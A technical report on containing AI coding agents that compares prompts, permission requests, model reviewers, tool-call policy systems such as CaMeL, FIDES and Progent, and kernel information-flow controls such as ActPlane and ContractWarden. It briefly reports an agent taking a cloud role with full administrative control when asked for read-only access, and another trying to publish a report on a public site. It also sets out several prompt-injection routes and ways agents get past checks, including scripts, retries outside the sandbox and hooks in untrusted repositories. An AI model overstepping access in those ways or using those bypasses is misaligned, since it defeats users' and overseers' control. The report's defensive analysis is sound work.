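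The second premise holds better for some tools than for others. A call to `send_email`, with a recipient, a subject and a text, describes nearly all of its effect, but a shell command such as `npm test` does not. Auto mode's reviewer partly makes up for this by examining scripts the agent wrote earlier in the session, but it cannot examine the code in a library that `npm` has just downloaded.

Checks on tool calls can also miss some of an agent's actions. Errico's specification compares several places to put these checks. A gateway between the agent and its tools covers tools that use a standard protocol, but misses shell commands, local files and direct database connections. A check built into the agent's own program can cover any tool, but only where a developer has added it, and a bug or hostile code in that program may bypass it. Pirch and colleagues found a related weakness in all four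 assistants they examined, which control file access at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text.

The kernel has neither problem for operations on the local machine, but the third premise does not hold for operations on other machines. When an agent deletes a cloud database, the developer's kernel handles only an encrypted request.

### The semantic gap

The main objection to kernel rules is that the kernel lacks information that many decisions depend on. When an agent sends an email, the kernel handles a connection to the mail service and some encrypted data. The system calls are the same whether the agent sends a report to the right manager or to a stranger with a similar name. Engineers use the term "semantic gap" for this difference between what a rule means to people and what the kernel can observe.

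Two incidents inside Anthropic show that whether an action is acceptable can depend on what the user asked for. In one, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control. In the other, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode stopped both actions because they did not match the requests. A kernel rule that let the agent reach the cloud provider and the code-sharing site, as many developers need it to, would have allowed both.

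*AgentKernel* adds cases that look normal at the level of system calls. A hostile instruction inside a tool's reply is well-formed data. The kernel handles an ordinary write when an agent saves a file based on a poisoned note from an earlier session, and an ordinary message between processes when one agent hands a task to another.

The AARM specification turns this objection into a formal requirement. Errico separates actions that are always forbidden, such as deleting the production database, from those that depend on context. Some context-dependent actions are normally allowed but wrong in a particular session. For example, an agent may have permission to read customer records and email partners, but emailing partners after reading the records may leak them. Other actions are normally forbidden but right when the user has clearly asked for them, such as deleting the user's own test data.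 If the context is too unclear for a decision, the system should postpone the action until it has more information or a person's judgment.

Errico rates kernel checks as the hardest to bypass, but says they have no access to the user's request or the session history. They can enforce rules that block a file or an address, but not rules that depend on context. A product with only kernel checks therefore cannot conform to AARM, and Errico recommends using them as a "backstop" behind a check that has access to the context.

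This is a strong argument against relying on kernel rules alone, but AARM's own checks have weaknesses. To detect an agent that has strayed from its task, AARM measures how similar in meaning each action is to the original request, and acts when the difference passes a threshold. This is a useful signal but not a firm limit, because a harmful action can resemble the request. The specification also treats the software that runs the agent as untrusted, yet accepts a check inside that software as sufficient by itself. Kernel rules can also take some history into account. Zheng and colleagues built ActPlane to make kernel decisions depend on earlier events, and report better compliance with policies than tool-call checks achieve, with a slowdown of 1.9 to 8.4%.

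The usual way to deal with the semantic gap is to enforce a coarser limit. The kernel cannot distinguish the right recipient from the wrong one, but it can cut off network access for a command that reads customer records. This prevents the leak but also blocks any legitimate email the command might have sent. Coarse limits can also make it harder for the agent to respond to a blocked action, because a sandbox often returns only an error such as "permission denied", and Zheng and colleagues found that agents struggle with errors that give no reason.

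Anthropic advises companies to contain the agent first and steer the model second, while Errico treats the kernel as the last line of defence. The right emphasis depends on the agent. A coding agent works mostly through a shell, so kernel limits cover much of what it does, including actions that are hard to see from its tool calls. An assistant that handles email and calendars acts mostly on remote services, so it has to be limited mainly by checks on its tool calls.

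### CaMeL and its two models

Some checks on tool calls offer firm guarantees, because fixed rules and not a model make the final decision. One example is CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025. It builds on Willison's proposal to divide an agent between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, use the example of a user who wants to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him a message about a meeting:

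1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program that calls the necessary tools. It never reads the chat messages.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It fetches the messages and labels them with their source and the people who may read them.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts Bob's address from the messages. The interpreter labels the result too.
4. Before the message goes out, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that allows or refuses the call on the basis of the tool, its arguments and their labels.

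Hostile text in the channel cannot add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never read that text. This property is called control-flow integrity. The text can still make the quarantined model return an attacker's address, and only the policy in step 4 can stop that. But a policy that refuses every recipient taken from untrusted messages would also block this user's request. The guarantee therefore covers only which steps the agent can take, and protection from bad data depends on the quality of the policies.

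*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the injections in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks. CaMeL assumes that the user's request, the system's instructions and the output of certain tools are trustworthy. It checks one tool call at a time, so it cannot naturally express a rule such as "resolve or escalate the incident ticket before finishing". CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks such rules against every path through the program before the program runs. It simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

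CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one agent read a database, another sent notifications and a third coordinated them, each protected by CaMeL. The coordinator put data from the first agent into its instructions to the second, whose privileged model then read hostile text in that data as the user's request. In tests on several models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time with CaMeL in each agent, which is a low measured rate but not a guarantee. No attacks succeeded with an extension that passes untrusted data separately from instructions.

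CaMeL also needs tools with a fixed meaning. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to agents that operate a screen with a mouse. A click might log in, delete a file or open an advertisement, depending on what is under the pointer, so a policy about clicks has little to check. The planning model cannot look at the screen, so it has to prepare for every situation in advance. Its programs had about 40 branches, compared with four for AgentDojo tasks, and the system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Attackers could not add steps, but a fake button could still lead the agent down a harmful branch already in the program.

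### Labels in FIDES

FIDES, from Microsoft, uses the same division between two models (*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, 2026), but it plans one step at a time. It gives every piece of data two labels (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025). An integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. Data that combines two sources is trusted only if both sources are, and only people who may read both sources may read it. For example, if Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dan may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

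FIDES checks the labels against fixed policies before each tool call. It allows an action with consequences, such as a payment, only if the agent chose it based on trusted data. It allows a message to be sent only if every recipient is permitted to read the contents.

A single untrusted email would normally make the whole conversation untrusted and block most later actions. FIDES therefore stores the email in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. If the plan depends on the email's contents, the quarantined model can return a restricted answer, such as yes or no to whether the email requests a meeting. A policy can accept that answer because one bit leaves almost no room for a hostile instruction.

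In AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent, 21 against FIDES with its policies switched off, and none with them on. The last figure is the researchers' correction of the benchmark's automatic count, which was three. Labelling was easier in the test than it would be in practice, because the researchers marked as untrusted exactly the fields that the benchmark's attacks could use. A company would have to work out which fields an attacker can reach.

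FIDES reduced what the agent could do. With GPT-4o, it completed 52.5% of banking tasks under FIDES, compared with 98.8% for the unprotected basic agent. Many of these tasks told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policies are designed to prevent. OpenAI's o1, a better reasoning model, completed more tasks than GPT-4o, and Peters-Gill and colleagues likewise found that the drop in performance from their extension shrinks as models improve.

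FIDES assumes that the user, the agent's configuration and the labels are trustworthy. It controls direct flows of data but not what someone could infer from the order or timing of the agent's actions.

### Rules that tighten in Progent

Progent uses rules for each task to limit which tools an agent can call and with what arguments. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. A model reads the request and writes rules that allow the agent only to search for that email. If the list turns out to require a summary on Slack, the model proposes new rules.

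A solver, a program that can prove whether one set of conditions contains another, then compares the new rules with the old. The new rules take effect automatically only if every call they allow was already allowed under the old rules. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) calls this property monotonic confinement. A rule that permits the use of Slack expands the agent's permissions, so it needs approval. A later rule that limits messages to the user's own Slack account only removes permissions, so it takes effect at once. If a hostile email leads the model to propose a rule for forwarding the inbox, that rule is also an expansion and needs approval.

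Progent reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. However, the test imitated a careless user by approving every expansion automatically, so the 1.0% reflects how well the model wrote the rules, not the guarantee. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates needed approval, so approval fatigue should be less of a problem than if the agent asked before every command.

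Progent guarantees that permissions never grow without approval, but not that the initial rules were right. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) stresses that Progent's protection depends on correct and complete policies. Progent also does not cover harmful text in an answer, or attacks that stay within the permitted actions, such as persuading the agent to choose a particular seller's product. One version runs as a proxy so that users need not change the agent, but it misses tools built into the agent.

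CaMeL, FIDES and Progent all trust the user's request, so a harmful request made through the user can pass their main check. A confidentiality rule might stop such a request from sending data out, if someone has labelled the data correctly. All three treat a tool call as one action, so they need a sandbox around any program that a permitted call starts.

### Five methods compared

A fixed rule makes the same mistake every time, so a developer can find it by testing and correct it, whereas the mistakes of people and models vary from one occasion to the next.

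| Method | Information available | Ways around it | Cost | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The whole conversation, including any hostile text | The model ignores the rule or follows a later instruction | A few tokens | Rare failures that are hard to predict |
| Permission request | The displayed command and what the person knows about the task | Careless approval, a misleading request, or a mode that skips requests | Time and interruptions | People approve dangerous commands, more often as a session goes on |
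| Model-based reviewer | In Claude Code, mainly the user's messages and the agent's tool calls | An action that looks authorised, or one hidden inside a program | Extra tokens and a short delay | Mistakes weak evidence for consent, and blocks a few harmless actions |
| Tool-call rule | The tool's name and arguments, and in some designs the data's labels | A route the check does not cover, or the later actions of a permitted program | Work on rules and labels, and some tasks that fail | Applies a wrong or missing rule every time |
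| Kernel rule | Processes, files and network addresses, but not the purpose | A kernel flaw, or a process outside the sandbox | Setup, exceptions for legitimate work, and usually a small loss of speed | Allows harmful use of a permitted file or site, and blocks harmless work |

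## Kernel rules that depend on earlier events

Most kernel limits allow or deny a request regardless of what happened before it. Suppose an agent has to read `customers.csv` to fix a bug and also has to reach `api.github.com`. A fixed list of permissions can allow both, which lets the agent upload the customer data, or forbid one of them, which stops the work. It cannot express a rule that depends on earlier events, such as "after reading this file, do not use the network". Nor can it express "run the tests before committing", because `git commit` should be allowed only if the tests have run since the last edit.

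*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that uploads a harmless status report to GitHub, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and then runs the identical upload command again. A monitor has to allow the first upload and stop the second, which it can do only if it has recorded the copy in between.

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes the rule "no sending after reading a file" as a machine with two states. In the first, the program may send messages. Reading a file moves the machine to the second, where any attempt to send ends the program. A commit rule can work in much the same way, with a successful test run allowing commits until the next edit.

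Such a monitor can base its decisions only on what the program has done so far. It can stop a commit that comes before the tests, but it cannot enforce "run the tests at some point", because the program could always still run them later. Schneider also explained why no such monitor can exactly enforce a rule that no information flows from a file to the network. Whether information has flowed depends partly on what the program would have sent if the file had been different, and the monitor observes only one run. It therefore has to enforce a stricter rule, which also blocks some harmless actions.

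### Labels that follow the data

A program can evade a rule that tracks only its own actions by saving data in a file for another program to send. Information-flow control therefore tracks the data. Someone labels a sensitive file, and any process that reads the file takes on the label, as does everything that process writes and every process it starts. A rule then needs to name only the label and the forbidden operation, such as connecting to the network, no matter how many steps come between them. FIDES applies this idea to tool calls, and an operating system can apply it to processes and files.

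Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues (2006) built a new operating system, HiStar, around such labels. The 2011 version of their paper, *Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar*, uses the example of a virus scanner, which has to read all of a user's private files. On Linux, a compromised scanner could send the files out itself, get another program to do it, or leave them in a temporary folder for its update program to collect. In HiStar, the private files have a label, and the scanner must take on that label before it can read them. After that, it cannot pass anything to the network or the update program. A separate 110-line program called `wrap` is allowed to remove the label and shows the result to the user. The user's privacy then depends on `wrap` and the kernel rather than on the scanner's 40,000 lines of code.

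Any HiStar program can create a label and decide who else may remove it. SELinux, which adds centrally written policies to Linux, requires an administrator to understand every application's rules, but HiStar does not.

*Information Flow Control for Standard OS Abstractions* (Krohn, Yip and colleagues, 2007) presents Flume, which adds labels to existing operating systems, Linux and OpenBSD. It lets Bob use a text editor he doesn't trust on his secret files. The editor can write only to files and processes with the same label, and only Bob's shell may remove the label, which it does to display the text on his screen. But Flume's security depends on the whole underlying kernel, which is much larger than HiStar's. A wiki adapted to Flume was 43% slower at reading pages and 34% slower at writing them.

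In both systems, a process has to request changes to its own label. The newer systems for agents change labels automatically, so ordinary programs such as `npm` work without modification. Krohn and colleagues had avoided automatic changes because such changes can leak information. A program may learn something from whether another program's label has changed.

### One password, label by label

Suppose a project keeps a database password in a file called `.env`. The developer gives the file the label `SECRET` and adds a rule that no process with that label may connect to the network. Assume for simplicity that the tests use a database file on the same machine.

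| Event | What happens to the label |
|---|---|
| The agent's shell starts `npm test` | Only `.env` has it |
| The test runner reads `.env` | The test runner gets it |
| The test runner starts a helper script | The helper inherits it |
| The helper copies its settings into `summary.txt` | `summary.txt` gets it |
| The test runner writes "12 tests passed" to `test.log` | `test.log` gets it |
| An upload script reads `summary.txt` and tries to connect | The script gets it, and the kernel refuses the connection |
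| A reporting script reads `test.log` and tries to connect | The script gets it, and the kernel refuses the connection |

The kernel correctly stops the upload script, because `summary.txt` contains the password. A rule that protected only `.env` would have missed this, since the script never opened that file. The reporting script is harmless, because `test.log` contains only a count of tests. But the kernel records only that the test runner read a secret and later wrote a file. It doesn't track which bytes came from where, so it has to treat `test.log` as if it contained the secret.

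This is over-tainting, and it gets worse over time. Programs that read a labelled file get its label and pass it to more files. After a day's work, much of the project may have the label. If the label also spreads through the pipe that carries a command's output, the harness gets the label when it reads the test results and can no longer contact the model.

One remedy is to let a trusted program remove labels, as HiStar does with `wrap`. But it is hard to know what the program releases. Even one yes-or-no answer from the virus scanner could reveal one bit of a private file, because a compromised scanner can base its answer on that bit.

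Another approach is to involve the user only when a label would block an action. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), a shell built at Microsoft, runs each command on a temporary layer over the real files. It applies the changes if the labels show that they are safe, and otherwise asks the user to approve or reject them together. It cannot undo a network request, so it blocks forbidden ones and lets the agent ask permission to try again. It also saves labels with the files, so the labels persist in later sessions.

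Kim and colleagues compared FLOWSH with a permissive sandbox that requested approval for every action it could not guarantee to be safe. On office tasks, FLOWSH needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it needed 22.5 times fewer approvals per completed task, and its completion rate was 9.7 points lower. The lower completion rates are a real drawback, though fewer requests should also reduce approval fatigue.

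Tether, from Google DeepMind, also runs each command on a temporary layer, and infers from the command's system calls which files may have influenced which others. On two collections of coding tasks, it stopped every attack within its scope and wrongly blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. Its scope excludes attacks that break no data-flow rule and attacks through databases and background services, which it can only block entirely.

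### The rules in 64 projects

For ActPlane, published in June 2026, Zheng and colleagues collected the `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md` files from 64 popular GitHub projects to find out how often developers give agents rules of this kind. Developers use these files to give standing instructions to coding agents. Of the 2,116 separate statements in the files, 1,361 (64%) required, forbade or set conditions on something the agent does. The rest described the project.

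| What a check would have to examine | Share of the 1,361 policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's reasoning or writing | 17% | Explain your reasoning before making changes |
| The contents of a file | 38% | Use `const` instead of `let` |
| One command, file access or connection | 29% | Never push to the main branch |
| Several events | 16% | Run the full test suite before committing |

The last three rows add up to the paper's main figure, the 83% of policies that the system can observe. It can't enforce all of these in the kernel, though. Rules about file contents are better left to linters, which check code for style and common mistakes. ActPlane covers the last two rows, which make up 45% of the policies. Rules that depend on several events are the smallest group, but 81% of the projects have at least one.

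Most of the rules are also incomplete as written. Only 26.4% of the observable ones name the exact commands and files. Another 64.2% require knowledge of the project, such as which command runs "the full test suite". The other 9.4%, such as a rule against updating libraries without approval, require knowledge of the current task. Among rules that depend on several events, 95% require knowledge of the project or the task.

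These percentages are approximate. Models extracted and classified the statements, and people checked a sample of 100. Zheng and colleagues also favoured recent projects about AI agents, whose developers may write more detailed instructions than most.

### The ActPlane rule language

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the agent should write the exact rules, because it has already read the project and knows which command runs the tests. They gave it a small language for this. In a JavaScript project, a rule about tests could look like this:

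```
source AGENT = exec "codex"

rule test-first:
  kill exec "git" "commit"
    if AGENT
    unless after exec "npm" "test" exits 0
      since write "**/*.js"
  because "Run npm test, then commit again."
```

The `source` line gives the label `AGENT` to any process that runs the program `codex`. Child processes inherit the label, so the rule also covers a `git commit` inside a script. The `unless` part allows a commit after the agent has run the tests successfully. If the agent then edits another JavaScript file, ActPlane kills any `git commit` until the tests have passed again. The `because` line is the explanation for the agent.

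A rule can also use `block`, which refuses an operation before it happens, or `notify`, which allows the operation and sends the agent a message. When a model translated all 607 policies within ActPlane's scope into this language, 66% of the resulting clauses used `notify`, 29% used `block` and 5% used `kill`.

The language matches programs by name, so a different Git client would not trigger the rule above. A rule about the files the client writes or the servers it contacts would still apply. The gate also depends only on the exit code of `npm test`, so a project with no useful tests can pass it.

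### Security hooks and the kernel engine

Before Linux opens a file, starts a program or makes a network connection, it calls its security hooks, which are points in the kernel where extra checks can refuse the operation. Landlock uses these hooks. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *LSM BPF Programs*, privileged users can also attach eBPF programs to them to add checks to a running system. These programs normally return 0 to allow an operation and an error code to refuse it. However, eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_LSM* warns that when a program is attached to a single cgroup, 0 refuses and 1 allows. A programmer who mixes up the two conventions could allow an operation that the check was supposed to stop.

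ActPlane uses security hooks for `block`. For `kill` it uses tracepoints, which report kernel events but cannot stop them, so ActPlane ends the process just after the operation. The loader's documentation includes a test for whether the eBPF security module is active, because blocking an operation in advance depends on that module.

The engine is small, about 1,800 lines of kernel code. It stores the labels of each process, file and network address as a row of 64 bits, one for each possible label. When a process reads a file, the engine combines their rows in a single operation that keeps every bit set in either. Then it compares the result with up to 128 rules. The largest project in the study had 66 policies, which leaves room under that limit.

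Labels accumulate and do not normally disappear. Zheng and colleagues suggest starting a fresh subprocess without the old labels when over-tainting becomes a problem. This can be safe only for labels from the agent's own rules, because an agent that could drop any label this way could escape any restriction. Zheng and colleagues state that an agent cannot clear inherited safety labels. They did not test long sessions, where over-tainting would matter most.

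### Adding restrictions without removing any

An agent that writes its own rules might weaken the ones meant to restrain it. ActPlane prevents this with policy domains, each covering a process and its descendants. A child domain inherits all its parent's rules. The agent can add rules to its own domain, for example to keep a sub-agent in one folder, but a checker in the kernel rejects any change that would remove or weaken an inherited rule. The checker also protects exceptions, so if an inherited rule forbids commits unless a certain event has happened, the agent cannot define a new label that would count as that event.

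An agent cannot change or remove rules loaded before it starts, whether a person or another model wrote them. It can only add its own, so an attacker who takes over the agent can weaken the policy only by leaving those extra rules out. The extra rules therefore don't protect against a hostile agent, but they help a cooperative one avoid mistakes.

### The test on 190 traces

To test ActPlane, Zheng and colleagues chose 38 of the 607 rules and had a model write five traces for each, or 190 in all. A trace is a record of a coding session up to a certain action. For each rule, two traces obeyed it, sometimes in ways that resembled a violation. The other three broke it through a direct tool call, a script, or a harmless-looking command that indirectly caused the forbidden action. The researchers replayed each trace and let an agent continue for up to five steps. The same model ran the agent and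 judged the outcome.

| System | Correct outcomes | Violations handled correctly, of 114 | False alarms, of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that reviews tool calls | 48.4% | 44 | 28 |
| Text patterns that match tool calls | 45.3% | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES | 48.9% | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 53.7% | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 75.8% | 86 | 18 |

All the systems performed about equally on direct violations. ActPlane did better mainly on scripts and indirect actions, where checks on tool calls often had nothing to detect. It also did better on rules about the order of events, because the other systems stored too little information about earlier steps.

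The researchers designed the benchmark to include these cases, which other benchmarks leave out. Two of the three kinds of violation were indirect, so the mix favours a system that works in the kernel. In everyday use the difference could be much smaller. Models wrote the traces, translated the rules and judged the results. People reviewed 50 randomly chosen judgments, plus those the judge had marked as doubtful, and agreed with all of them. A second model gave a similar overall result of 77.4%.

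A separate test used 361 tasks from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of workplace and personal tasks that can lead an agent to do something harmful, such as leaking credentials. Without ActPlane, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 of them. ActPlane stopped 78 of these, or 74%, using rules that a model had written from the task description alone. The 28 it missed included cases of harmful messages, harmful file contents, and changes inside a separate service that its hooks did not cover. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it.

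ActPlane slowed a replay of an agent's commands by 1.9% with 32 rules active. A build of the Linux kernel, which starts many processes and opens many files, took 6.5% longer with 32 rules, and the slowdown stayed below 8.4% with 100. No rule fired during these measurements, so the results exclude the time an agent spends reading a refusal and trying again.

### Clear refusals and their cost

Where a sandbox usually returns a bare error, ActPlane sends the agent a message that explains which rule applied and what to do next.

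ActPlane detected about the same share of violations with explanations (77.2%) as without them (75.4%). The judge counted 97.7% of the detected violations as corrected when agents received explanations, compared with 31.4% when they received only the bare error. The size of that difference depends partly on how the judge counted. Zheng and colleagues told it to count a violation as handled if the agent received a visible message that identified the problem, even if the agent then did not finish the task. A clear explanation meets much of that standard by itself, so the 97.7% is good evidence that the agents learned what was wrong but weaker evidence that they then did the right thing.

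The explanations also raised the number of false alarms from 1 to 18 out of 76 harmless traces. The rules themselves probably did not get worse. Many ActPlane rules only notify the agent, and a notification without text has no effect, so an overly broad rule of this kind goes unnoticed without explanations. With explanations, the agent is told that it has broken a rule when it hasn't, and may drop a legitimate action.

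### Contracts that a person approves

In September, Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ContractWarden*, proposed a simpler system that gives the final decision to a person. It works like this:

1. The user lists the files and folders that need protection.
2. A model proposes one of three settings for each: `allow`, `deny` or `no_egress`. With `no_egress`, a process may read the file but then loses access to the network.
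3. The user confirms or changes every setting. Together, the settings form the contract for the task.
4. A privileged program loads the contract into the kernel while the agent's command waits.
5. The command starts only after the whole contract is in place. If anything goes wrong, it does not start.

Like the `SECRET` label in the example, the `no_egress` restriction spreads through files, child processes, pipes and local sockets. ContractWarden checks it when a process creates a socket, connects, and each time it sends data. The last check matters because a process may already have an open connection when it reads the protected file.

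Cui and colleagues wrote 19 security tests and ran each 30 times, and ContractWarden passed all 570 runs. The version of ActPlane they compared it with fully passed 9 of the 19 tests, partly because it did not check data sent over existing connections. The comparison reveals a gap in ActPlane, but it does not show which system is better overall, because they derived the tests from ContractWarden's goals, ran each only once on ActPlane, and did not test most of ActPlane's rules about the order of events.

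ContractWarden slowed file operations by 12 to 13% in a virtual machine and by 36 to 62% on a physical computer. ActPlane slowed the same operations by 33 to 61% in the virtual machine and by 137 to 179% on the physical computer. These figures are far above the 1.9 to 8.4% in ActPlane's own tests because the programs in this comparison did almost nothing except read files. An agent spends much of its time waiting for a model, so these delays would slow it much less.

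ContractWarden has several limits that Cui and colleagues acknowledge:

- It does not protect a file that the user forgot to list.
- A file can get the restriction when a restricted process opens it for writing, even if nothing secret goes into it, so over-tainting remains a problem.
- It has no way to lift the restriction from a running process. Removing a file from the contract does not restore network access to a process that has already read it.
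- It cannot allow some destinations and block others. A restricted process loses the whole network, so a harness that picks up the restriction cannot reach the model.

Nor did they study how well people choose the settings, or whether they start approving them without reading, as users of permission requests do.

### Who writes the rules, and what happens when they are wrong

In ActPlane's study, a model translated all 607 policies into valid rules for about three cents each, and only two needed a second attempt. But a valid rule can still have the wrong meaning. In the 190 traces, rules that were too broad caused 17 of the 18 false alarms. Rules that were too narrow caused misses, which are more dangerous because nothing reveals them. The developer may believe the kernel is enforcing a rule and so give the agent more freedom.

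The researchers then gave the translating model evidence from the 28 violations that ActPlane had not handled correctly, and let it revise its rules once. The revised rules handled 26 of them correctly. This shows that a model can repair a rule when someone points out the mistake, but the researchers tested the repairs on the same cases, so the rules may do less well on new ones.

The risk also depends on who wrote the text that the model translates. The safety test used the user's task description, which would have been hard for an attacker to change. A project's instruction file is riskier because the project may come from a stranger. New rules can only add restrictions, so a malicious file could not use them to give the agent more access. It could still block useful work, and because the explanation attached to a rule is fed directly to the model, it could contain a prompt injection. Rules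 from a downloaded project therefore need to be treated with as much suspicion as the rest of its text.

Tether can catch some translation mistakes. Its rules are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. A policy writer can state a general requirement, such as no network access after reading a sensitive file, and prove that the detailed rules always satisfy it. If a rule has a loophole, the proof fails. The proof does not help if the policy writer forgets a requirement or fails to mark a file as sensitive.

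ContractWarden's three settings are easier for a person to check than a page of rules, although they cannot express "run the tests before committing". It seems sensible for a person to approve a short list of protections for passwords and customer data before the agent starts, and for the agent to write its own rules about tests and documentation, where a mistake does less harm. For the important rules, a developer can also run a small version of ActPlane's test by trying a permitted action close to the limit, then the forbidden action, once directly and once from inside a script.

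## What the boundary leaves out

Even a correct rule restricts only the processes that run under it, and an agent usually consists of more than its shell commands. Cornelißen (*Agenten-Sandbox*, 2026) counted four coding agents with a built-in sandbox by October 2026: GitHub's Copilot, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. According to the University of Vermont's guide for its users, *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, the most common mistake is to assume that the built-in sandbox restricts everything.

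### Claude Code outside its sandbox

Anthropic built Claude Code's sandbox around shell commands, so most other parts of the program run outside it.

| Part of Claude Code | What limits it |
|---|---|
| Shell commands and the processes they start | The sandbox, when it is on |
| Built-in tools that read and edit files or fetch web pages | Permission rules, which Claude Code checks itself |
| Hooks, plugin monitors, local Model Context Protocol servers, and language servers (which analyse code) | Only the user's own rights |
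| Commands that the user has excluded from the sandbox, and retries outside it | Permission rules before they start, then only the user's own rights |
| Control of the screen and mouse | A permission request for each application |

If a developer uses Claude Code's sandbox settings to stop commands from reading `~/.ssh`, the built-in file-reading tool can still open the folder. A permission rule that denies reading the folder blocks both the tool and the commands, because Claude Code also adds such rules to the sandbox's configuration.

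Hooks and local tool servers are a larger gap. Anthropic points out that the built-in file tools do not start arbitrary code, whereas hooks and local tool servers are separate processes that run unconstrained on the host. Remote tools add another risk because their owners can change them after the user has approved them. Anthropic recommends trying remote tools on fake data first if they are not in its reviewed directory.

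When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may also ask to run it again outside. In manual mode the user decides, in auto mode the reviewing model decides, and in the mode that skips permission requests the command runs. If an existing rule allows the command, the retry needs no further approval. A developer who allowed every `curl` command to avoid repeated questions has therefore allowed them outside the sandbox too. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false turns these retries off.

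Some tools, such as Docker, do not work inside the sandbox, and users can exclude them from it. An exclusion is broader than it looks if the tool acts on project files, because the agent can edit those files.

A user can put everything behind one boundary by running Claude Code itself in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's open-source sandbox runtime. The harness's credentials are then usually inside the boundary too. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, if Codex runs with full access inside a container, a malicious project can send out anything the container holds, including Codex's credentials. OpenAI's example container includes bubblewrap so that commands can run under narrower limits inside the container.

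### Defaults in Codex and Copilot

Unlike Claude Code, Codex starts with its sandbox on. It recommends read-only mode in folders without version control, where changes are harder to undo. It also requires approval before it calls an outside tool that is described as destructive, but the tool's author writes that description, so the rule depends on the author's honesty.

Codex normally leaves tool servers outside its sandbox, but users can put them inside. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) includes an example that does this with the `codex sandbox` command.

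The sandbox in Copilot's command-line version covers more processes. When it is on, tool servers and language servers run inside it by default, according to GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings*. But the Copilot desktop app leaves its sandbox off unless the user or the company turns it on, and the app's local settings do not apply to sessions in the cloud or on a remote machine. A company comparing these products needs to check both whether the sandbox is on and which processes it contains.

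### Failing open and failing closed

When a limit cannot work, it fails closed if the action does not happen and fails open if the action goes ahead anyway. According to Anthropic, Claude Code fails open by default but shows a warning. A developer at the keyboard may notice the warning, but nobody is there to read it when an agent runs overnight on a server.

Copilot fails closed. The app accepts a policy before it knows whether the operating system can enforce it, then checks when the first sandboxed shell starts. If the system cannot enforce the policy, the shell stops with an error. On Windows, for example, a command fails if the system cannot guarantee that access to a forbidden folder is blocked. Similarly, Codex does not run an action if its automatic review fails or takes too long.

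Failing closed reduces availability, because one missing package can stop a whole team's work. It is still the right choice for a company that relies on the sandbox in place of permission requests. If the system failed open, the same fault would remove the protection while nobody is checking the commands.

Administrators can make Claude Code fail closed through managed settings, which override a developer's own. This takes three settings: `enabled` turns the sandbox on, `failIfUnavailable` makes Claude Code exit if the sandbox cannot start, and `allowUnsandboxedCommands`, when set to false, stops Claude Code from retrying commands outside the sandbox. With these settings, Claude Code will not start on native Windows, where it has no sandbox. A company with Windows computers has to move those users to a Linux environment or leave their machines out of the policy.

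These settings restrict the agent more than the developer. A developer can still exclude commands or add writable folders in personal settings, because Claude Code merges such lists and administrators cannot lock most of them. Developers can usually also type commands that run outside the sandbox, as they could in any terminal. This is acceptable if the company trusts its developers and the agent cannot edit their settings. The sandbox blocks the agent's commands from changing most of the `~/.claude` folder, which contains those settings.

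### Settings read before the user trusts a project

A repository can contain settings for the agent, and those settings can define hooks. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder before it works there, but it used to read the project's settings at startup, before asking. A hook from a stranger's repository could run before the user had agreed to anything. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws like this. It fixed them by making Claude Code wait until the user confirms that they trust the folder before it reads or runs anything from the project's configuration.

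No limit on shell commands would have covered this, because the hook was part of the harness. Anthropic now advises developers of similar products to treat opening a project or loading its configuration with the same suspicion as a request from the internet.

Answering "yes" to the trust question still lets a project change some of its own limits. Claude Code ignores a repository that tries to turn off the file rules or allow Apple Events, but a repository can normally exclude commands from the sandbox. Before version 2.1.285, a repository could also turn retries back on when the user's personal settings had turned them off. Someone who only wants to read a colleague's code may not expect to approve any of this. The three managed settings also close this gap, because they make Claude Code ignore repository settings that loosen the sandbox. Depending on the setup, Codex may keep a new folder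 read-only until the user explicitly trusts it.

### Policies that never take effect

A company's policy can also fail before it reaches the process it is supposed to restrict. Someone has to write it correctly and deliver it to each machine, and the agent's harness has to support every setting in it. A failure at any of these steps may not produce an error.

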